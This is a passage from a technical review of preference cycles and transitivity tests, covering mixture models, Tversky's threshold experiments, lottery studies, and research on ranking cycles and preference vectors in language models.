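Each column has a two-to-one majority, and the three majorities form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Pooling answers across three wordings can create a cycle in the same way, but the experimenter can separate those answers by wording. In a mixture, whatever selects the ranking is hidden from the experimenter.

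The adviser has only one criterion, distance, but she applies it from three places and so gets three rankings. So even strong evidence for a mixture of rankings would not show that the chooser has several criteria.

Two noise-free rankings can't produce a majority cycle. If one determines more than half the answers, the majority matches it on every pair. If each determines exactly half, an option wins a majority only when both rankings place it higher, and no consistent ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A. By the same reasoning, a larger set of rankings can't produce a cycle if one of them determines at least half the answers.

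Two rankings can produce a cycle, however, if one of them is noisy. Suppose 40 per cent of answers follow the ranking A, B, C without error. The other 60 per cent come from a Bradley–Terry chooser with the opposite ranking, which picks C over B and B over A 73 per cent of the time, and C over A 88 per cent of the time. Overall, A beats B 56 per cent of the time, B beats C 56 per cent of the time, and C beats A 53 per cent of the time. The noisy chooser errs more often when two options are close in its ranking, so the error-free ranking wins on A versus B and B versus C.

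### The triangle inequality

Mixtures can't produce cycles of every strength. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking of the three options makes either one or two of them true. It can't make all three true, because that would be a cycle, and it can't make all three false, because that would be the reverse cycle. If every answer follows some ranking, the average number of true statements must also lie between 1 and 2. That average is the sum of the three choice probabilities, so

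1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture of rankings allows. Three probabilities of 0.9 add up to 2.7, which no such mixture can produce. If some of those answers came from a fixed cycle and the rest from rankings, the cycle would have to supply at least 70 per cent of them, because a cycle contributes 3 to the average and a ranking at most 2.

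Choice probabilities can satisfy either the triangle inequality or weak stochastic transitivity while violating the other. For example, Regenwetter and colleagues' second adviser picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time. These probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Majority cycle? | Could a mixture produce it? |
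|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | No | No |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The noise models satisfy the triangle inequality too. A Thurstone chooser that draws fresh scores for all the options in effect draws a ranking. A sum below 2 could therefore come from either several stable rankings or noise around a single ranking.

With up to five options, checking the inequality on every triple is a complete test for a mixture of rankings, but larger sets require checking more conditions. Wasson and colleagues asked about seven moral principles, so they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and had a computer check whether any weighting of them reproduced the model's 21 choice probabilities.

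The test requires the model's actual choice probabilities. At temperature 0, a language model with the adviser's probabilities would appear to make each of the three choices 100 per cent of the time, and the experimenter would wrongly rule out a mixture.

### Can mixtures explain human cycles?

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a mixture of transitive preferences can explain nearly all reported cycles. They reanalyzed 107 sets of choices pooled across people, many from experiments that had reported intransitivity. Only 12 sets fell outside the range that such a mixture allows, four of them by a statistically significant margin, which is about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. In the experiment in which Tversky reported cycles, they found a significant violation in one of the eight people.

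They also ran their own experiment, in which 18 students chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Of the 54 resulting datasets, two violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same student.

To check that the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers with probabilities picked at random from outside the permitted range, and the test rejected 77 per cent of them. But a random set of ten probabilities is usually far from any mixture. The test would be much less likely to detect a person who follows a cycle only some of the time.

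A more basic problem is that a chooser with genuine cycles can still have choice probabilities within the permitted range. Suppose a chooser follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A on two-thirds of occasions and the reverse cycle on the rest. Its three choice probabilities are all 2/3, the same as the adviser's, although it never follows a ranking.

The order of the answers could distinguish this chooser from the adviser if its state lasted for several questions. If both were asked all three questions on the same day, the adviser would always give a ranking and this chooser would always give a cycle. But if each drew a new state before every answer, both would give the forward cycle 30 per cent of the time and the reverse cycle 4 per cent of the time, so we could not tell them apart by their answers.

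Regenwetter and colleagues' analysis assumes a new draw for every answer. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes this assumption and argues for analyzing whole patterns of answers. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, object that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-positive rates and that the tests' results don't replicate within the same person.

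An experimenter can make a language model's answers independent by asking each question in a separate conversation. This makes the analysis of choice probabilities valid but loses the evidence from patterns in the answers. Asking all three questions in one conversation might recover that evidence, but the model would see its earlier answers and might try to be consistent with them.

### Testing language models against a single ranking

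Chawla and colleagues give a reason to expect mixtures in language models, which learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many raters who may apply different standards. The researchers had seven open-weight models judge which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life.

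Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair many times. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, each with the options in both orders, for a total of eight conditions. They labelled the options with random letters.

They first asked whether one noisy ranking could explain the answers, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two figures:

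P(A over C) ≥ max[ P(A over B), P(B over C) ].

Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, and so does Thurstone's when every option has the same spread, because the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C.

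For each triple, Chawla and colleagues measured how far P(A over C) fell short. To estimate how much shortfall to expect by chance, they ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a curve in which a wider gap in win rate never lowered the stronger item's chance of winning. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from that curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the measured ones.

The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every combination of model and task. They stayed larger when the researchers repeated the test separately within each of the eight conditions, so differences between wordings and a simple preference for the first option can't explain the result. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 on the runaway car.

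But failing strong stochastic transitivity is much easier than producing a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues' second adviser fails it while keeping the ranking A, B, C. A single ranking can also fail it if one option is noisier than the others. For example, if A has an average of 1.3 and a spread of 3 in Thurstone's model, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, then A beats B 54 per cent of the time, B beats C 92 per cent, and A beats C only 67 per cent.

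*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. The noisy option meets this condition. Chawla and colleagues' result therefore rules out a single ranking with the same noise on every option, but not a single ranking with noise that varies between options.

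### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. In this model, each answer begins with a draw of ranking k, with probability π_k. With probability α_k the answer is then a coin flip, which allows for models that say they are choosing at random. Otherwise it follows that ranking's scores, s_k. In full,

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · exp(s_kA) / (exp(s_kA) + exp(s_kB)) ].

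They summarized each fit with an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
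| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Some of the rankings make sense as values. Human answers to the runaway-car questions, pooled over many people, split into three rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours saving children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, favours saving law-abiding people of high status. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human one (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3's rankings fit neither description.

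The highest counts deserve some caution because the researchers capped the number of rankings at five, and in simulations the method recovered up to four well but did worse with five. In eight combinations of model and task, the fit gave essentially all the weight to one ranking, yet the same answers had violated strong stochastic transitivity in every condition. Something other than a mixture of this kind must have caused those violations. One of the eight, OLMo 3 on half-lives, had an excess of 7.7 points, among the largest in the study.

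To check whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most combinations, with the largest gains on the runaway car and half-lives. The gain was small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though several models had more than one ranking there.

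This is good evidence that a single Bradley–Terry ranking misses real structure in the answers. It is weaker evidence for a mixture, because Chawla and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with other models that allow cycles. They mention attribute-wise comparison as a possible source of cycles but don't test it. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise, in which the scores of related options rise and fall together.

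The factual questions show why extra rankings need not be separate criteria. A city has only one population, so conflicting values should not produce different rankings by population. DeepSeek-R1 still put Denver third of the 50 cities in two rankings that together had 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in its main ranking. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". A single ranking in which only Denver's place was uncertain could produce similar violations. Chawla and colleagues do not claim an internal mechanism for any of the rankings, and suggest examining the models' activations or written reasoning to check whether the rankings are real.

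### Comparing options one attribute at a time

A mixture can't explain a cycle in which the model gives all three answers with near certainty, because the sum would be close to 3. Attribute-wise comparison can. Tversky described a general version, the additive difference model. The chooser takes the gap between two options on each attribute, converts each gap into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. With two attributes, A beats B if

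φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) > 0,

where a₁ and b₁ are the values of A and B on the first attribute. The difference functions φ₁ and φ₂ set how much a gap of a given size counts. They increase with the gap, and reversing a gap reverses its sign.

The three job candidates from earlier, A, B and C, have ability scores of 2, 3 and 4 and experience scores of 6, 4 and 2. If the employer counts an experience gap at face value and an ability gap as 1.5 times its square, A beats B because A's experience advantage counts for 2 and B's ability advantage for only 1.5. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because the ability gap between them counts for 6 and the experience gap for only 4. The employer's preferences form a cycle even though the employer ignores no information. The threshold rule is an extreme case of this model, in which small ability gaps count for nothing.

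Tversky proved exactly when such a chooser avoids cycles. With two attributes, its choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if the two difference functions have the same shape up to a change of scale, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(t·d) for some positive number t. To see why this is enough, substitute it into the formula. A beats B when φ₂(t(a₁ − b₁)) is greater than φ₂(b₂ − a₂). Since φ₂ always increases, this is the same as t(a₁ − b₁) > b₂ − a₂, or

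t·a₁ + a₂ > t·b₁ + b₂.

The curve no longer affects the comparison, and each option has a single score. In the example, squaring the experience gaps too would restore the ranking A, B, C.

With three or more attributes, difference functions that share a shape can still produce cycles, and only straight-line functions rule them out. Suppose A scores 3, 2 and 1 on three attributes, B scores 1, 3 and 2, and C scores 2, 1 and 3. If each gap counts as its square, A's 2-point lead over B on the first attribute counts for 4, while its two 1-point deficits count for 2 in total, so A beats B. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the chooser has a cycle despite treating all three attributes identically.

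When the difference functions are straight lines, the model becomes a weighted sum of the attributes. Any chooser that combines its criteria in a weighted sum with fixed weights gives each option a single score, so it never cycles, however many criteria it has. A model without preference cycles may therefore still have several criteria, and a low cycle rate is not evidence against them.

### Smooth differences and the threshold rule

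Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared a smooth version of Tversky's model with the threshold rule, using his gamble data and four replications. Any two of the five gambles are between one and four steps apart in prize and odds. In the smooth version, the preference for the bigger prize changes steadily with the number of steps, d:

P(bigger prize) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁d))).

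In the threshold version, the preference has one strength below a certain number of steps and another strength above it.

For one of Tversky's participants, the best fit was a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. The fitted probability of choosing the gamble with the bigger prize is 82 per cent when the gambles are one step apart, and it falls to 64, 40 and 20 per cent at two, three and four steps. This person would therefore choose the first gamble over the third and the third over the fifth 64 per cent of the time each, but would choose the fifth over the first 80 per cent of the time.

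Individual data existed for 90 people. A Bayesian comparison, which favors models that predict the data well without being too flexible, included two attribute-wise models, one smooth and one with a threshold. For 41 people, one of these two models had the most support and its fitted values implied a cycle. For 26 of the 41, the fitted values also broke the triangle inequality. Where the evidence distinguished the two models, it usually favored the smooth one. Compared with an unconstrained model, only the smooth model had strong support as the source of a cycle for 31 people, and only the threshold model did for four.

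These figures overstate how common such choosers are, because Tversky's study and one replication included only people whose early answers suggested a cycle. Ranyard and colleagues found four such choosers among the 18 unscreened students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment.

The two teams disagree partly because they ask different questions. For the participant described above, Regenwetter and colleagues found that a mixture could plausibly have produced the data (p = 0.34), while Ranyard and colleagues found that the smooth model predicted the same data more than 10,000 times better than a general mixture did. Both findings can be right. A general mixture predicts imprecisely because it allows almost any weighting of 120 rankings. But a well-chosen mixture could come very close to this person's fitted probabilities, because they never add up to more than 2.08 on any triple.

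The gambles also limit what the smooth model can show about criteria. Prize and odds always change together, so the data show only their net effect at each distance. A single evaluator that responded to the distance between two gambles would fit the data equally well.

### Removing one criterion

The two mechanisms should respond differently if an experimenter can disable a criterion. Suppose the experimenter removes the adviser's ranking B, C, A, and the other two rankings share its weight equally. A now beats B every time, but the other two pairs fall to 50:50, so the cycle disappears without leaving a complete ranking. With three equally common rankings, the experimenter would have to remove two to get decisive choices on every pair.

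In attribute-wise comparison with two attributes, removing either one leaves a decisive ranking. The employer ranks the candidates A, B, C by experience alone and C, B, A by ability alone.

Strengthening a criterion should also end the cycle. In a mixture, the cycle ends once one ranking determines half the answers. For the employer who squares ability gaps, the cycle exists only while the multiplier is between 1 and 2. Experience decides every pair below 1, and ability decides every pair above 2. Gradually strengthening the ability criterion should therefore produce the ranking A, B, C, then the cycle, then the ranking C, B, A.

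## The view that one evaluator judges each pair in context

A chooser with a single evaluator and a single criterion can also have cyclic preferences. Its rule may apply only to pairs, such as "take whichever is more likely to pay more". Or it may give each option a score that depends on the other option in the pair. In both cases the cycle is real and repeatable, and an experimenter has no second criterion to remove.

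### Picking the likelier winner

Three portfolios pay out independently of one another:

| Portfolio | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A | $4 million with probability 2/3, otherwise $1 million |
| B | $3 million for certain |
| C | $5 million with probability 1/3, otherwise $2 million |

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, imagine a fund manager who offers a reward for picking the portfolio that earns most. A broker who wants the reward should compare two portfolios by which is more likely to earn more than the other.

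A beats B when A pays $4 million, which has probability 2/3. B beats C when C pays $2 million, which also has probability 2/3. C beats A if C pays $5 million (1/3), or if C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total probability of 5/9. So the broker picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described this paradox in 1959. The broker cares only about earning more than the rival portfolio and applies the same rule every time, so the paradox doesn't depend on any conflict of values. All three portfolios have the same average payoff, $3 million. The broker isn't obviously making a mistake either, since the rule gives the best chance of the reward in each pair. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues more generally that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

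A broker who makes no errors makes all three choices with certainty, so the three probabilities add up to 3, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Another broker might imagine one payoff for each portfolio and take the higher, picking A over B 67 per cent of the time, B over C 67 per cent, and C over A 56 per cent. The majorities still form a cycle, but the sum is 1.89, which a mixture of rankings can produce, because imagining a payoff for all three portfolios always puts them in some order. A cycle that satisfies the triangle inequality may therefore come from one evaluator with lopsided noise.

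The likelier-winner rule is also an extreme case of Tversky's additive difference model, one where a gap counts the same whatever its size. The gaps here are all in money, whereas those in the job example were in ability and experience. So an additive difference formula can fit a set of choices well even if the chooser doesn't have several criteria. The two views also overlap in the literature. *Do intransitive choices reflect genuinely context-dependent preferences?* suggests that preferences may depend on context because people compare attributes separately.

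Engineers can build the same capacity into one learned preference function. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the usual difference between two scores and adds a term that can represent cycles.

### Lotteries built on the paradox

Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries with a similar structure and gave them to 100 students, who each played out one of their choices for real money. In the triple that produced the most cycles, every prize had a one-in-three chance:

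| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

The likelier-winner rule predicts that people will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In the first round of choices, all 59 students who produced a cycle produced the reverse one, choosing Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Of these, 26 repeated it in a second round.

Across the ten triples built this way, 26.5 per cent of answer patterns were cycles, and they ran 19 to 7 against the predicted direction. An older type of gamble, included for comparison, gave 6 per cent. Coin flips would give 25 per cent, so the average alone is weak evidence, but noise can't explain the triple above, and neither can a mixture that draws a fresh ranking for each answer. Under such a mixture, the probabilities of the three answers that form a cycle add up to at most 2. The chance of that cycle is their product,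 which is at most 8/27, or about 30 per cent, and the rate observed for that triple was nearly double this limit.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to estimate error rates and still found real cycles. In the three triples with convincing evidence, he estimated that 51, 34 and 38 per cent of students had true preferences that formed the reverse cycle. The 51 per cent figure, for the triple above, is the least secure because the model assumes that true preferences don't change between rounds, but 33 students left the reverse cycle and only 13 joined it. The model fitted the other two triples well. Birnbaum rejected the likelier-winner rule as a description of these students, and Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted that the reverse cycles had the better support. Butler explained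 that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction because their lotteries also copied features of older gambles that usually produce cycles the other way.

One evaluator can still account for the reverse cycle. Birnbaum considers a rule that compares two lotteries prize by prize:

advantage of X over Y = Σ ± |xᵢ^α − yᵢ^α|^β

The rule raises each prize to the power α, so each extra pound counts for less than the last, and takes the gap between the two results. It then raises that gap to the power β and adds it if X's prize is larger or subtracts it if Y's is. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.7, big gaps count for relatively little, and the rule produces the likelier-winner cycle. With β = 1.3, big gaps count for more, as they might for someone who expects to regret missing the £27, and it produces the cycle the students showed.

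This flexibility is also a weakness, because the rule can produce six of the eight possible patterns of choice, depending on α and β, so a good fit is unsurprising. The rule also applies only if students matched the first prize in one lottery with the first prize in the other, and the second with the second, even though the lotteries paid out independently.

Butler and Pogrebna also altered the triple to test whether the cycles would disappear. They lowered X's lowest prize to £5 and Z's to £3, and raised Z's top prize to £30. These changes made X the likelier winner against Z, so the rule now gives the ranking X, Y, Z. Cycles fell from 119 of 200 answer patterns to 42. This drop fits the rule's prediction, but most of the cycles that disappeared had run in the direction the rule forbids.

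The students' rankings of all three lotteries give the most direct evidence that context affects how they judge a pair. Students chose Z over Y, the certain £10, 129 times, but in 97 of those cases (75 per cent) they ranked Y above Z when X was also on the list. When students faced the same two-way choice again, about 32 per cent of answers reversed across all ten triples. Adding X clearly changed how students compared Z with Y.

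Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people choosing between a gamble and a sure thing look mainly at the size of the prizes, and that adding X shifts their attention to the odds. But someone who believes in several criteria could give the same explanation, with one criterion for prizes and another for odds. The experiment shows that context matters, but not how many evaluators respond to it.

### A score that moves with the prompt

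A single score can also produce a cycle if an option's score depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an evaluator always gives B a 6 and C a 5, but gives A a 7 when comparing it with B and a 4 when comparing it with C. Then A beats B by 7 to 6, B beats C by 6 to 5, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a score of this general kind inside Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted one utility per task from these choices, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues.

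They then showed the model each task alone and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from a weighted sum of these activations. The weights define a direction, which they call the preference vector.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model did worse on both, so the preference vector probably reflects more than the task's topic.

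The probe's score also changed when the prompt changed the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", then measured how much the probe's score and the model's choices changed. For tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

A harder version set two preferences against each other. The prompt might describe the model as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, and the task might be a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. This result is the most favorable to a single evaluator, because one number combines two opposing considerations and tracks the choice.

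To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers steered Gemma by adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. At the strongest setting, 6 per cent of the typical size of the activations, the chance of choosing the favored task rose to about 0.99, and with the signs reversed it fell to about 0.01. A random direction at the same strength had no effect.

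Steering had almost no effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. The swing between positive and negative steering was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering also had little effect. The evidence that models use this direction to choose therefore comes mainly from Gemma.

### One direction across several personas

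Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to adopt personas, such as a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist they labelled "evil". If each persona had its own evaluator, a probe trained on the default assistant should predict little about the other personas' preferences beyond what they share with the assistant's.

The evil persona is the strongest test because its utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146. A probe that had only learned the assistant's preferences should do no better than that. The assistant's probe correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243 when applied to activations under the evil prompt. Probes also beat the corresponding baseline in all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona. Steering with the assistant's vector worked under all six persona prompts, moving the chance of choosing the favored task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on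 average.

The transfer is far from complete, however. Among the six non-assistant personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on but only 0.43 with those of the persona it was tested on. When the researchers fine-tuned a sadistic character into Qwen, probes barely transferred between it and the default assistant (−0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other). The researchers suggest that larger models may keep different personas' preferences more separate.

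Given these gaps, it is still possible that the model has separate parts, though these need not be the criteria behind a preference cycle. A persona, for example, normally lasts for a whole conversation, but a cycle requires the balance between parts to shift from one pair to the next under the same prompt.

### Why the preference vector doesn't settle the matter

A shared direction may combine several criteria. Suppose a network has an ability evaluator and an experience evaluator that both feed into one final score. Adding enough to A's final score will make A win every time, just as it would if a single evaluator had produced the score. The swing from 0.01 to 0.99 shows that the direction can control the choice, but not how many criteria normally feed into it.

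The method also couldn't have found a cycle. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on utilities from a Thurstone model, which treats any cycle as error. They also showed the model each task alone, so each task has a single probe score under a given prompt, and such scores always form a ranking. They didn't compare A's score when B is in the prompt with A's score when C is in the prompt. The cheese experiment makes it plausible that these scores would differ, but an instruction to love cheese is a much stronger intervention than the presence of another task.

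Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, shows how hard it is to detect a preference that exists only when two options are compared. He trained small networks to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, using a language model's activations. A network that scored the replies separately was right on 64.9 per cent of pairs, and one that read both together was right on 65.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the result does not settle whether reading the replies together helps. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive test if only a few pairs belong to cycles, because separate scores will predict nearly all the rest. A better experiment would compare the two networks on triples already known to cycle, and would use the model's own choices, since Kirin's data record what people preferred.

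When Gilg and colleagues ablated the preference vector from Gemma, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices. After they projected the vector out, a second probe tracked preferences under different personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. Gemma evidently has other ways to reach the same choice. These could be further copies of one evaluator or separate criteria that usually agree, and a cycle that survived the removal of this one direction would be consistent with either.

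### Interventions that could separate one evaluator from several

Changing the options can distinguish some single-evaluator rules from each other. Raising portfolio C's top payoff from $5 million to $50 million doesn't change the likelier-winner rule's choices, because C still wins in the same cases. A rule that gives extra weight to big gaps should favor C more. But a chooser with separate criteria for odds and prizes could also favor C more, so the experimenter still has to intervene inside the network to tell the two apart.

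If one evaluator produces the cycle, shrinking all its outputs should push the three choices towards 50:50 together, an effect called flattening here. Amplifying the outputs should preserve the cycle and make each choice more decisive. If several criteria produce the cycle instead, strengthening one of them should eventually end it, as it did for the employer when ability came to decide every pair.

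The experimenter could also block the influence of context. In the example with shifting scores, suppose the experimenter holds A's activations at the values they take when A appears alone, and A then scores 5.5 beside either rival. B now beats both A and C, and A beats C. This change from a cycle to a consistent and still decisive ranking can be called a collapse. A rule that exists only for pairs, like the likelier-winner rule, might not give A a separate score, so blocking the comparison could instead flatten the choices toward even odds.

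The cycle can therefore collapse even without a second criterion, so the experimenter has to check which ranking is left. Disabling one evaluator in the two-part hiring machine leaves the other's ranking, but a single evaluator that judges the pair as a whole has no separate part to disable. The test works only if the experimenter leaves the ability scores intact, since both machines use them.

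## Triples built so that a cycle is predicted in advance

If an experimenter knows that an employer ignores ability gaps of 1 point or less, they can choose three candidates for whom the employer's preferences will form a cycle, predict the direction of the cycle, and choose three others whom the employer will rank without one. A planned trade-off is a set of attribute levels chosen this way, so that a stated hypothesis predicts a cycle and its direction before anyone collects data.

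A chooser with no preference would match such a prediction only by chance. Its majority choices would form the predicted cycle in one triple out of eight, so it would produce six or more predicted cycles in ten separate triples only about once in 2,000 experiments. A habit of picking the first option can also produce cycles, but their direction depends on the order of the options, not on the candidates' scores.

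Even when a predicted cycle appears, it could come from distinct criteria or from a single evaluator that judges each pair in context, because such an evaluator can also follow a predictable rule. For example, Butler and Pogrebna designed their lotteries around a rule with only one criterion.

Planned triples also avoid a problem with counting cycles. With an odd number k of options, at most (k + 1) / (4(k − 2)) of the triples can be cyclic. This maximum is 50 per cent for five options and 27 per cent for 51, and it approaches 25 per cent, the rate expected from coin flips, as the list grows. Tversky therefore recommended asking about a few well-chosen options many times rather than many options a few times each.

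### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed his five gambles around the threshold rule. Each step down the list offers a smaller prize but better odds. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the odds only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in the odds would be hard to judge. He predicted that people would choose the bigger prize when two gambles were one step apart and the better odds when they were at opposite ends of the list.

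He first screened 18 Harvard students. Each chose three times between every pair of neighboring gambles and between the two gambles at the ends. He kept the eight students who usually took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and the better odds in the end pair. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten possible choices 20 times in all. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember.

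Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and five of the violations were statistically significant. One student took the bigger prize 75 to 85 per cent of the time when the gambles were one step apart, but 15 per cent of the time when they were at opposite ends. Another described the threshold rule almost exactly when interviewed. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

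Tversky kept only people whose early answers fitted his prediction, which is open to the objection that some of them could have passed by luck. Coin flips would satisfy the screening rule 5 times in 32, or for about three students out of 18. He replied that selecting people by an independent test has no bearing on whether a given person consistently violates transitivity. He was right on that point, because the main experiment used fresh trials, and someone who had passed by luck would have no tendency to repeat the pattern over the next five weeks. But six out of eight is not an estimate of how common such people are, and he didn't offer it as one, because he wanted to know whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles at all.

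A mixture of rankings can also fit most of these students' choices, but it does not predict the direction of the cycles, as the threshold rule does.

### Changing the size of the steps

If the threshold rule causes the cycles, changing the steps should change how many people show them. Tversky tested this with 36 other students, who each made choices from three sets of gambles. The first set was the original five gambles. He counted how many students met the screening rule in each set.

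| Set | Step in the chance of winning | Step in the prize | Students who met the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/24 | 25 cents | 13 |
| II | 2/24 | 25 cents | 6 |
| III | 1/24 | 10 cents | 8 |

The results changed as the rule predicts. In Set II, the odds of neighboring options differ enough for more people to notice. In Set III, the bigger prize is hardly worth having.

However, the evidence is modest. If all 36 students had chosen by coin flip, five or six would have met the rule in each set, so only Set I is clearly above chance. A student could also meet the rule without producing a cycle. The five pairs form a single loop, and a student who took the bigger prize in exactly three of the four neighboring pairs gave answers that fit a ranking.

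### Measuring each person's threshold

People differ in how large a gap they will ignore, so one set of options will not produce cycles in everyone. In a second experiment, Tversky adjusted the options to each person. He asked 36 students to choose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Across a list of ten applicants, intellectual ability rose by 3 points at each step, while emotional stability fell by 6 and social facility by 10.

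Each student first chose one option from each of the 45 pairs. For every possible threshold, Tversky counted the choices of the lower-ability option when the ability gap was no larger than the threshold, and added the choices of the higher-ability option when the gap was at least that large. The threshold with the highest total was his estimate for that student. For one student, it was 9 points.

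Fifteen students showed the expected pattern clearly enough to continue. Tversky sorted them into four groups by threshold and wrote five new applicants for each group. Neighboring applicants differed in ability by less than the threshold, those two steps apart differed by roughly the threshold, and those further apart differed by more. About two weeks later, the students chose between the applicants in each of the ten possible pairs three times.

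Their majority choices formed cycles in 30.7 per cent of triples. The threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, while the best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9 per cent. The rule did better for 11 of the 15 students. The observed rate is not far above the 25 per cent that coin flips would give, so the stronger evidence is that students' choices between neighboring applicants went the opposite way from their choices between distant ones, as planned.

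The instructions may have encouraged students to use the threshold rule. They told students that ability would naturally matter most, that the other scores had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. This nearly describes the rule, so the experiment shows that people can follow such a rule without noticing the cycles, but not that they would adopt one unprompted.

### A more precise fit that produced few cycles

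Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, fitted the options to each person much more precisely. They tested theories in which a chooser compares two gambles event by event and gives disproportionate weight to large differences, as someone who expects to feel regret might.

They first found, for each of 54 students, a series of money amounts that the student treated as equally spaced. The series began at €20. The computer searched for an amount x₁ such that the student was indifferent between these two gambles:

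- a one-third chance of x₁, otherwise €11
- a one-third chance of €20, otherwise €16.

The rise from €20 to x₁ then exactly makes up for getting €11 instead of €16. The computer next replaced €20 with x₁ and searched for x₂, and so on up to x₅. Each step makes up for the same loss, so each is worth the same to that student. The average series was €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40.

In the second stage, Baillon and colleagues measured how each student weighed a large gap against a small one. After they excluded four students who gave erratic answers, 35 of the remaining 50 appeared to give large gaps extra weight.

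They then built 14 triples from each student's own amounts. In one of them, three events were equally likely:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
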